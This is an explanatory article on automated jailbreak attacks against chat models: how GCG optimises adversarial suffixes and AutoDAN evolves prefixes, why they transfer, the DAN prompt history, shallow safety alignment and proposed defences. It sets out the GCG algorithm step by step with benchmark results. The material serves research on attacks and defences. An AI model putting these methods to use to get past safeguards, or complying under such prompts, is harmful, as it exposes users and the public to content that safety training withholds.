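# Universal adversarial suffixes (GCG) and evolved jailbreak prefixes (AutoDAN), and why they transfer between language models

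## Refusals, jailbreaks and adversarial inputs: the background

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. People found the first jailbreaks by trial and error, and in 2023 two methods automated the search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which builds an adversarial suffix, a short and mostly meaningless string added after the request. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu et al., 2023) introduced a method that evolves a jailbreak prefix, a passage of readable text placed before the request. Both searches run on a model the attacker has a copy of. The resulting text often works on other models too, including commercial ones the attacker can reach only through a chat window, and nobody has a complete explanation of why.

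### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer of $H$ tokens, after a prompt of $n$ tokens, is therefore a product:

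$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each factor depends on the prompt and also on whatever the model has already written.

A chatbot user writes only part of the prompt. The software places the user's message inside a chat template, which usually starts with the operator's instructions (the system prompt), followed by a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The user can't change the markers, so some fixed text always stands between an attacker's last token and the model's first. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this is an obstacle for attackers.

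A model fresh from pretraining on web text has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Refusals come from two kinds of later training. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open model of that name, describes both in full. In the first kind, plain fine-tuning, annotators write a prompt together with a good answer, and the model learns to predict the tokens of the answer. Meta stopped after 27,540 such examples. In one, the prompt asks for a brutal roast with plenty of swearing, and the annotator politely declines and offers constructive feedback instead.

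The second kind, preference optimisation, starts from comparisons. An annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers from the model and picks the better one; Meta gathered more than 1.4 million of these choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called a reward model then learns to give each answer a score $r$. Its training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

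where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss falls as the preferred answer pulls ahead. The chat model then trains to produce answers that score well. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves.

Meta used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the goals conflict. Detailed bomb-making instructions, for example, are helpful to the person who asked for them but unsafe. Giving safety feedback more weight doesn't resolve the conflict. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), it often produces a model that refuses too much and is less useful.

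All of this training makes the tokens that begin a refusal likely after a harmful request, and the tokens that begin an answer unlikely. The model can still produce the answer, and a jailbreak raises the probability that it will.

### Jailbreaks written by hand

The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced the most famous jailbreak to a Reddit post of December 2022. The poster, a 22-year-old college student, had told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", who was not bound by any rules. Within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked and suspected that OpenAI had blocked it (the company declined to comment). They reworded it and posted new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0 added a game in which ChatGPT lost points whenever it dropped the character. By April, Fortune (2023) described a community of anonymous Reddit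 users, tech workers and professors who wrote such prompts. AutoDAN takes its name from the DAN series and starts its search from prompts written by people.

Researchers usually measure how well a jailbreak works by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a compliant answer. A stated judge, which may be a keyword list, another model or a person, decides whether each answer is compliant, and it can be wrong. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 handwritten jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of an ordinary prompt. They tested 55 of them, five from each of the eleven largest families, on questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. On GPT-3.5, the average ASR was 0.685, and the best prompt reached 0.998.

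Those figures somewhat overstate how well the jailbreaks work, because the question set included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which the models often answered anyway. GPT-3.5 complied with about 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. Prompts that people had written for ChatGPT also worked on other models, and the best ones reached 0.910 on Google's PaLM 2 and 0.950 on the open model Vicuna. Jailbreaks therefore transferred between models before anyone automated the search for them, so peculiarities of GCG or AutoDAN can't wholly explain the transfer.

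OpenAI responded with an update in November 2023, after which Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of the prompts had an attack success rate (ASR) below 0.1. But altering a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their ASR from 0.477 to 0.857.

The standard account of why such prompts work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways safety training can fail. One is called competing objectives. A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, the researchers told GPT-4 to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction is harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then very unlikely to come next. When they changed the required opening to "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. DAN exploits the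 same conflict by giving many instructions about the character and requiring replies to begin with the character's name.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Large models learn to read Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, but their safety training probably contains few or no harmful requests in that form. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 would answer encoded requests that it refused in plain English. Attacks that exploited the two failures succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts the team evaluated, against models including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

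That is good evidence that the two ideas are useful for making jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they describe what happens inside the model, which has remained an open question. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated them as a prominent hypothesis about something poorly understood, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) used mismatched generalisation as the hypothesis for its experiments.

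### Adversarial examples, from pixels to words

GCG also descends from older research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network produce wrong outputs. The classic case is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice that cause an image classifier to mislabel it. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if a given number in the input increased slightly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs.

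Gradients work very well for attacking images because pixels are numbers, so the attacker can repeatedly change every pixel a little in the direction the gradient indicates. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker working with text has to swap one token for another. Each swap is a large change, and a gradient is reliable only for small ones. Trying every possible suffix is also infeasible. With the 32,000-token vocabulary of Meta's LLaMA models, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes.

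A language model converts each token into a list of continuous numbers, called its embedding. Zou and colleagues found it close to trivial to attack a model by optimising these numbers directly. But the resulting numbers typically don't correspond to any actual token, so an attacker usually can't enter them into a public chat window, which accepts only text.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a more practical compromise. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 to mark which character it is, and took the gradient with respect to that list. If $J$ is the classifier's loss, the estimated effect of replacing character $a$ with character $b$ is

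$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible swap, whereas the naive method needs a separate run for each. Small changes were enough to change a classifier's prediction. In one news story about Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the prediction from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

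HotFlip needed a new search for every text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) averaged the gradient over batches of inputs to search for one sequence of tokens that would work on all of them. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Once someone has found such a trigger, anyone can copy and paste it without access to the model's weights or knowledge of the search.

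Universality and transfer are easily confused. A suffix or prefix is universal if it works on many requests it was not optimised for, and it transfers if it works on a model it was not optimised for. The model used in the search is the source model, and the other is the target model. A string could work on many requests but only on its source model, or it could work on many target models but only for a single request.

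Wallace and colleagues found both properties. In a test where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, they optimised one-word triggers on two models and then tried them on a third. On pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, the third model lost about 90 percentage points of accuracy, slightly more than the first two did. A trigger that made the small version of GPT-2 produce racist text also worked on a version about three times the size. Their partial explanation for the sentence-pair result was that effective triggers such as "nobody" matched known biases in the training data, so models trained on the same data had learned the same bad shortcut.

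The next step towards GCG was *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which searched for words that would draw out what language models know. Because the gradient was unreliable, the method used it only to shortlist promising tokens for one position, then ran the model on each candidate and kept the one that did best. Some of the resulting prompts were nonsense to a human reader, yet they steered the model better than sensible ones. On film reviews, for example, the model RoBERTa scored 91.4% with a machine-found prompt and 85.2% with a handwritten one.

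By June 2023, the parts of an automatic jailbreak existed, but it was unclear whether they would work on a chat model with safety training. Carlini and colleagues tried two of the best text attacks available, ARCA and GBDA, allowing each to choose up to 30 tokens. They wanted to make the model emit a short toxic phrase in the middle of a harmless conversation. ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training. On Vicuna, ARCA reached 8% at best, and GBDA 1%.

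The attacks' failure against Vicuna is weak evidence that the model is safe, because the same attacks miss most solutions that are known to exist. Carlini and colleagues tested them on a set of GPT-2 puzzles, which they built by brute force so that they knew each had a solution. ARCA solved 11% of the puzzles and GBDA solved 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 31%.

They then attacked models that accept images, with no real limit on how far the image could change, and succeeded every time. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, passes its images to an unmodified copy of Vicuna, so the same language model that had resisted text attacks failed once the attacker could use continuous inputs. They conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed. GCG followed within weeks, with Carlini and Nasr as co-authors.

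### The requests and models used for testing

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to measure GCG, and later work on jailbreaks has used it heavily. Half of it consists of about 500 harmful strings, between 3 and 44 tokens long, and an attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the string exactly. The other half consists of about 500 harmful requests, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. A version of Vicuna without safety training generated most of the entries from examples the researchers supplied.

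Three open models from 2023, all since overtaken, often appear as sources and targets. Vicuna, which the research group LMSYS released in March of that year, is Meta's original LLaMA fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT. It went through no RLHF, so its refusals are largely an imitation of ChatGPT's. The imitation is fairly good. In tests by Shen and colleagues, Vicuna complied with about 48% of the off-limits questions when nobody attacked it, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for Dolly, an open model with hardly any safeguards. Guanaco is another fine-tuned LLaMA, released alongside QLoRA, a training method that needs less memory. Only Llama-2-Chat, from July 2023, went through both kinds of safety training, for which Meta used its own annotators and a reward model just for safety.

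## The common goal of both attacks: a compliant first sentence

GCG and AutoDAN search in very different ways, but both look for text that makes an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is how to", a likely start to the model's answer. Zou and colleagues wrote this goal as a loss. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, including the attacker's text, and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ is the opening, the loss is

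$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

Liu and colleagues took the same loss over for AutoDAN, which uses its negative as the score that decides which prefixes survive.

Suppose the opening has three tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.2, the second 0.5 given the first, and the third 0.9 given the first two. The probability of the whole opening is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the loss is −ln 0.09 = 2.41. A better suffix or prefix might raise the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, which gives the opening a probability of 0.456 and a loss of 0.79. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each token adds a separate share to the loss. The first token's share falls from 1.61 to 0.51, about two thirds of the whole improvement.

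Zou and colleagues targeted a compliant first sentence rather than a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker wrote may be unlikely for that particular model. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that worked on many.

The target opening repeats the request, as in "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". When Carlini and colleagues attacked models through images, they often needed to target only the first token. Zou and colleagues thought this was risky with text alone, because the easiest way to get a "Sure" may be to change the subject. A suffix that amounted to "Nevermind, tell me a joke" would make "Sure" very likely, but the model would then tell a joke. Changing the subject is much less useful when the target includes the request.

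### Why a compliant opening usually leads to a compliant answer

Both attacks depend on models continuing to comply once they have started. One explanation is what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives: a refusal is an implausible continuation of an enthusiastic "yes". Simply asking for such an opening was a weak attack. On 32 harmful requests, it got harmful answers from GPT-4 22% of the time, compared with 3% with no jailbreak, and none from Claude v1.3. GCG and AutoDAN instead keep changing the prompt until the model is likely to produce the opening.

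Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied where in an answer safety training has its effect. They used 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers prefilled its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue from there, the figure fell to 2.1%. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing just the first few words.

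The chat model's probabilities suggest that this is roughly what happened. In harmful answers, they differed sharply from the base model's for the first few tokens and much less after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case, a model would give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and the rest, given that token, a probability of 1. The whole answer would then have a probability of 0, but an attacker who could force the first token would always get the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat was not quite that fragile, giving a harmful answer 42.1% of the time after a prefill of five harmful tokens and 57.0% after forty.

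Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to make a bomb and then refuse. RLHF scores the model's own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, training almost never includes an answer with a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, added a possible mathematical explanation for shallow training. They showed that if the base model, once a few words into a refusal, gives each next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the model's weights is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. When $\epsilon$ is small, those positions contribute little to training, which therefore mostly changes the early tokens. But the assumption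 is strong. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probability rose steeply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, where the bound is too loose to be informative. The argument therefore doesn't prove that shallow training arises this way.

A forced opening doesn't seem to stop a model from recognising that a request is harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, prefilled the answers of small open models with "Sure, here is". In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. Yet the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt signalled harmfulness just as strongly for the requests it answered as for those it had refused. This result is partly built into the method, because a prefill comes after the prompt and can't alter how the model processed it. A more informative experiment blocked the early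 part of the answer from drawing on the prefilled words. This reduced harmful continuations, including in a base model without safety training, where they fell from 64% to 25%. Kwon concluded that the opening works mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, and that little of the effect is specific to safety.

This only partly applies to GCG and AutoDAN, because they change the prompt and so can also change how the model interprets the request. To try to remedy shallow training, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples of answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Harmful continuations after a five-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, with little loss of general usefulness. GCG's ASR on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, so shallow training was a large part of why GCG worked. But on the requests used for the prefill test, GCG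 still succeeded 18.4% of the time (down from 36.5%), far more often than prefilling did. The suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the rest of the answer, and it probably does more than secure the first few words.

### The first token

Most of the difficulty is in the first token. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss of each token in the opening while GCG ran on Llama-2-Chat. After 100 steps, the first token's loss was still above 10, a probability below 1 in 22,000. When the search targeted only that token, its loss was close to zero within 100 steps. GCG's loss counts every token in the opening equally, and the researchers argue that the easier tokens mask the signal from the hard one.

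Few of the suffixes found for the first token alone produced harmful answers, which fits Zou and colleagues' worry about jokes, but they were good starting points. The team's method, DeGCG, targets the first token and then the full opening. With the same total number of steps, it raised the ASR on Llama-2-Chat from 19.5% to 39.0%. The test requests came from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark with its own trained judge.

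The advantage partly carried over from one model to another. Starting a search on Llama-2-Chat from a first-token suffix found on another model, Starling, gave an ASR of 29.6%, compared with 12.6% when the starting suffix came from ordinary GCG. With two other source models, the gain was only 2 to 5 percentage points. The team attributes the carry-over to "Sure" being the same target for every request, which makes a suffix that elicits it less specific to particular requests or to one model. This is weaker than true transfer, because the attacker still optimises against the target model and needs its weights. Still, it suggests that the weakness different models share is mostly in how they can be made to produce a compliant first word.

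### When the opening and the answer come apart

A low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) described a GCG suffix that gave the affirmative opening a probability of more than 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B. The model produced that opening but then wrote something harmless that almost mocked the attacker. Some models also refused in their first sentences and then answered anyway. Geisler and colleagues therefore call the loss "inconsistent", meaning that lowering it needn't make the attack more successful.

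Their alternative scores whole answers. A judge model rates how harmful the target's sampled answers are, and the search favours prompts that raise the expected rating. They left the rest of GCG largely unchanged and measured the ASR on 200 HarmBench requests:

| Model attacked | Affirmative opening | Judged harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
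| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

The same judge guided the search and counted the successes, which could have inflated the new method's results, although the researchers saw no systematic problem in a random sample of answers. The difference was most striking on a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. GCG succeeded 2% of the time with the usual loss and 23% with the new one. A defence can therefore look nearly perfect because the attack is optimising the wrong objective.

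In one run that Geisler and colleagues followed step by step, the affirmative opening became less likely again after the model had started to give harmful answers in its own words. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *AdvPrefix*, though they kept the idea of a target opening. They found that "Sure, here is" often leads to incomplete or unrealistic answers, and that its fixed wording makes the search harder. Openings chosen for each model raised GCG's success on Llama 3 from 14% to 80%, as scored by a judge meant to catch such answers. Safety training had apparently taught Llama 3 to avoid a familiar phrase more than to avoid complying.

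### Models that reason before they answer

Both attacks date from a time when a chat model's first token was also the first token of its answer. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning first, so an attacker who controls the opening words controls only the start of the reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers found that attacks on the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models generally succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer. In many cases, with important exceptions, the success rate approached zero.

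In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against a small open model that they had trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety. Optimising the opening of the final answer would have taken too much computation, so they made GCG target the first words of the reasoning. Sometimes the model produced those words but the attack still failed. In some of these cases, the model wrote a harmful answer in its reasoning section and then gave a safe final answer. In others, it wrote "Sure, here's a guide to" and switched straight to a refusal. The model resisted about 90% of the attacks, compared with about 82% for a model that had learned to reason by imitating examples. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search or a better-chosen target might do more damage.

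Reasoning doesn't always make models more robust. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed the benefit on open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden from the attacker. When attackers had access to it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reported that malicious suffixes succeeded 29.9% of the time against reasoning models and 7.7% against other models. Those averages cover only six models, three of which had a rate of zero, while the others ranged from 23.1% to 47.4%. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), reasoning reliably protects against forced response openings, but its value against attacks in the prompt, where GCG and AutoDAN operate, depends on the model and the set of requests.

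### Refusals that recover partway through

Others have followed Qi and colleagues in training models to refuse later in an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers, well past the opening, 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that cut the average success rate of prefilled openings from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. The rate was at most 5.5% for three of them, so prefilled openings must still have worked on the other two nearly half the time on average.

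Refusing later in an answer may not be enough either. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful phrase at a random point in a refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful, even after a long stretch of refusing. Models tend to continue whatever came last, at any position in the answer, so the researchers argue that training should teach models to break off from harmful text wherever it appears.

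One way to do that may be to make better use of signals already present inside the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reported that interrupting an answer to re-insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn brings out a clear internal signal of whether the text is harmful. The signal at these tokens grows stronger as the answer gets longer, and it is much stronger than the signal at the answer's own words.

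*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to assess each request and commit to a decision before replying. The trained model's differences from the untrained one spread across the assessment, peak near the decision and fade afterwards. Overwriting the decision still made replies more or less safe, depending on the direction of the change, but the training also made the reply itself harder to steer. An attacker would therefore gain more from controlling the decision than from making the reply start with "Sure, here is".

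## GCG: searching for a suffix token by token with gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) builds a suffix by changing one token at a time. Each token position is a coordinate, and GCG uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try there. The search is greedy because it keeps whichever change works best at each step. The attacker starts with a harmful request followed by a placeholder, usually 20 exclamation marks. GCG changes only the placeholder and leaves the request, the chat template and the model's weights fixed.

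### One step of the search

The most obvious way to improve a suffix would be to try every possible replacement for every token and keep the best. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that would mean running the model about 640,000 times to make a single change. Zou and colleagues cut this to 512 runs by using the gradient to decide what to try. Each step of GCG has four parts:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current prompt. This gives the gradient of the loss, $\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$, at every suffix position $i$, where $e_{x_i}$ is the one-hot vector of the token now in that position. The gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. A strongly negative entry predicts that the token would lower the loss.
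2. At each position, list the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Draw a batch of $B$ swaps at random. For each swap, pick a position and then a token from that position's list.
4. Run the model on each of the $B$ altered suffixes, compute the true loss, and keep the suffix with the lowest.

The next step starts from the new suffix and computes a new gradient. Zou and colleagues used $k=256$ and $B=512$ and ran the search for 500 steps. With 256 candidates for each of the 20 positions, the lists hold 5,120 swaps, and GCG tests 512 of them per step, about 26 per position. Over 500 steps it makes 256,000 tests. These account for nearly all of the computing because each step needs only one backward pass.

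Unlike HotFlip, GCG doesn't subtract the current token's entry from the new token's. All the candidates for one position replace the same token, so the subtraction wouldn't change their order.

At each step, GCG replaces the current suffix with the candidate that has the lowest loss in the batch, without checking whether it improves on the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. Zou and colleagues took the suffix with the lowest loss from each run to try on other models.

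GCG searches over tokens, but an attacker pastes text into a chat window, and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) may not split that text the way the search did. If the search put "sun" next to "flower", for example, the tokenizer might read a single token, "sunflower", and the model would get a different suffix from the one GCG tested. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents an open toolkit of text-search methods, and its version of GCG discards any candidate whose tokens would change when converted to text and back.

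### Why GCG tests its candidates

Suppose the current loss is 2.41, as in the earlier example of a three-token opening, and the batch contains just three swaps:

| Swap | Change predicted by the gradient | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.51 | 2.55 |
| B | −0.6 | 1.81 | 1.90 |
| C | −0.2 | 2.21 | 2.30 |

A search that relied on the gradient alone would choose A, which would raise the loss. GCG tests all three candidates and chooses B, which raises the probability of the opening from 9% to about 15%.

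The predictions can be this far off because, as with HotFlip, the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a more specific problem. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of the current token and $\mathbf{e}_v$ that of a candidate $v$, the candidate's entry in the gradient is

$$g_{vi}=\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}\,\mathbf{e}_v$$

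This product combines how good a swap's direction is and how far the swap goes into one number. Imagine embeddings with only two numbers, where the loss falls fastest along the first. One swap moves the embedding by (2, 0), which is the best direction. Another moves it by (3, 4), which is mostly sideways and two and a half times as far. The second swap ranks higher because 3 is more than 2, even though the gradient's prediction is less reliable over a longer distance.

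GCG can tolerate bad predictions because it uses the gradient only to list candidate swaps, then chooses among them by their true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reduces computation by replacing the gradient with an estimate and leaving the rest of GCG unchanged. The estimate needn't be accurate as long as it puts enough useful swaps on the lists.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments suggest that the testing matters more than the gradient. They ran 14 search methods against four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, and capped each method at the same amount of computing, roughly enough for one run of the original GCG. For each of 15 harmful requests and three random starts, they ranked the methods by the lowest loss they reached. HotFlip, which makes the swap with the best gradient without checking the loss, ranked significantly below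 every other method.

A method called RAL did far better without using a gradient. It fills its lists at random, then tests candidates much as GCG does. Its average rank was about 5 out of 14, compared with about 4.5 for GCG, a difference too small to be significant. RAL tests only 32 swaps per step, so it can take many more steps with the same compute.

Gradients still seem to help. PAL, which is similar to RAL but uses gradients, had an average rank of about 3, two places better than RAL. That gap is larger than the 1.48 places needed for significance, but PAL also tests more swaps per step (128), so the gradient may not explain all of it. An attacker can't run RAL through a chat window, because it requires the probability the model gives to each token of the opening, which a chat window doesn't show.

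### The difference from AutoPrompt

GCG is very similar to its predecessor AutoPrompt, except that AutoPrompt chooses one position at the start of each step and considers replacements only there. GCG considers every position and lets the losses decide which one changes. Zou and colleagues called this a "seemingly minor change" and ran both methods with the same settings to measure its effect. They also tested PEZ and GBDA, which search in a different way. The table gives each method's ASR:

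| Model | Method | Exact harmful string | Suffix made for one request | One suffix, 25 training requests | Same suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
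| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

GCG is far better than AutoPrompt at making a model output an exact harmful string. In this test, the 20 optimised tokens are the user's whole message, and the harmful strings average 16 tokens. AutoPrompt often came close, with an average loss on Vicuna of 0.5 compared with 0.1 for GCG, but getting most of a string right counts as a failure.

If any compliant answer counts as a success, the attack methods perform almost equally well on Vicuna. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more thorough safety training, GCG leads by 11 percentage points when each request gets its own suffix and by about 50 points when one suffix is used for all requests. An attack that matches GCG on an easy model can therefore be much weaker on a harder one.

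Considering all the positions probably helps because some positions already hold good tokens at any given step, and AutoPrompt wastes a step whenever it picks one of those. The settings may also have put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. With one position and a list of 256 tokens, there are only 256 different swaps to test, so a batch of 512 must contain many repeats.

*Claudini* (2026), a later comparison, suggests that GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt isn't limited to these settings or to jailbreaks. It tested published search methods, with the same amount of computing for each, on making five open models produce ten randomly chosen tokens. The task included no harmful request, so refusals didn't affect the results. GCG reached an average loss of 4.43 across the models, compared with 9.24 for AutoPrompt.

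PEZ and GBDA try to get round the discreteness of tokens by optimising continuous numbers. PEZ keeps a continuous embedding for each position. At every step it finds the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to adjust the continuous embedding. GBDA keeps a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary for each position, adjusts those, and draws tokens from them at the end. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 16 random starts for every target and kept the best result, but neither produced any of the target strings exactly. Both also did badly in the two comparisons from 2026, ranking among the weaker methods in Ben-Tov and Sharif's and averaging losses of about 11 in *Claudini*.

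All the parts of GCG existed by 2020, and Zou and colleagues wondered why nobody had built such an attack earlier. They suspected that researchers had been concentrating on simpler targets such as text classifiers. Fooling a classifier is only impressive if the altered text still means the same thing to a person, so a method that produced gibberish would have seemed pointless. Someone attacking a chatbot wants the answer, so it doesn't matter much what the suffix looks like.

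### One suffix for many requests

The basic version of GCG produces a suffix for one request on one model. To make a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues kept the four-part step but summed the gradients and losses over several requests, which share the suffix but each have their own affirmative opening.

For example, suppose two requests each have a loss of 2.0. One swap would lower the first request's loss to 0.5 but raise the second's to 3.2, for a total of 3.7. Another would lower the losses to 1.6 and 1.7, for a total of 3.3. GCG chooses the second swap, although the first swap is much better for the first request.

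GCG clips each gradient to a length of 1 before adding them, so that a request with a very large gradient can't determine the lists almost by itself. The clipping doesn't affect the losses used to choose between the candidates, so a request with a high loss can still have a lot of influence on that choice.

GCG starts the search with a single request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than starting with every request at once.

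Summing the losses can make the search keep optimizing for requests it has already jailbroken while neglecting harder ones, as *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out. The loss on a jailbroken request can stay well above zero because the model may comply in words other than the target opening. In attacks on classifiers, an example usually adds little to the loss once the classifier has made the desired mistake.

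The same approach extends to several models by summing the losses and gradients over models as well as requests. Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third using those two models plus the 7B and 13B versions of Guanaco, all with 25 requests. This takes far more computing because, with 25 requests and two models, GCG has to run a model 50 times to test one candidate, or 25,600 times per step once all the requests have been added.

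The models also need to share a tokenizer. Losses are single numbers, so they can always be added, but a gradient is a list with one entry per vocabulary token. Adding two such lists makes sense only if each entry refers to the same token in both, rather than, say, "house" in one and a comma in the other. Vicuna and Guanaco are both fine-tuned versions of LLaMA and use its vocabulary, so their gradients can be added.

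An attack that optimises embeddings can't combine models in this way even if they share a tokenizer, because each model has its own embeddings. In GCG, the models need to share a tokenizer only during the search. The finished suffix is text, so an attacker can try it on a model with any tokenizer.

To measure universality, Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix against a single model on 25 harmful requests, then tested it on 100 new requests. The suffix for Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of the new requests and the one for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 84%, almost the same as on the training requests (100% and 88%), so the suffixes generalised beyond the requests used to optimise them.

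The new requests were similar to the old ones, though, because all of them came from AdvBench, most of which a single language model had generated. In a similar test by Xiao and colleagues with requests from HarmBench, a suffix that GCG had optimised on 20 requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 43.7% of 200 test requests. So 84% is probably too high as a general estimate, although the two experiments also used different judges and prompts, so the gap doesn't show that AdvBench is twice as easy.

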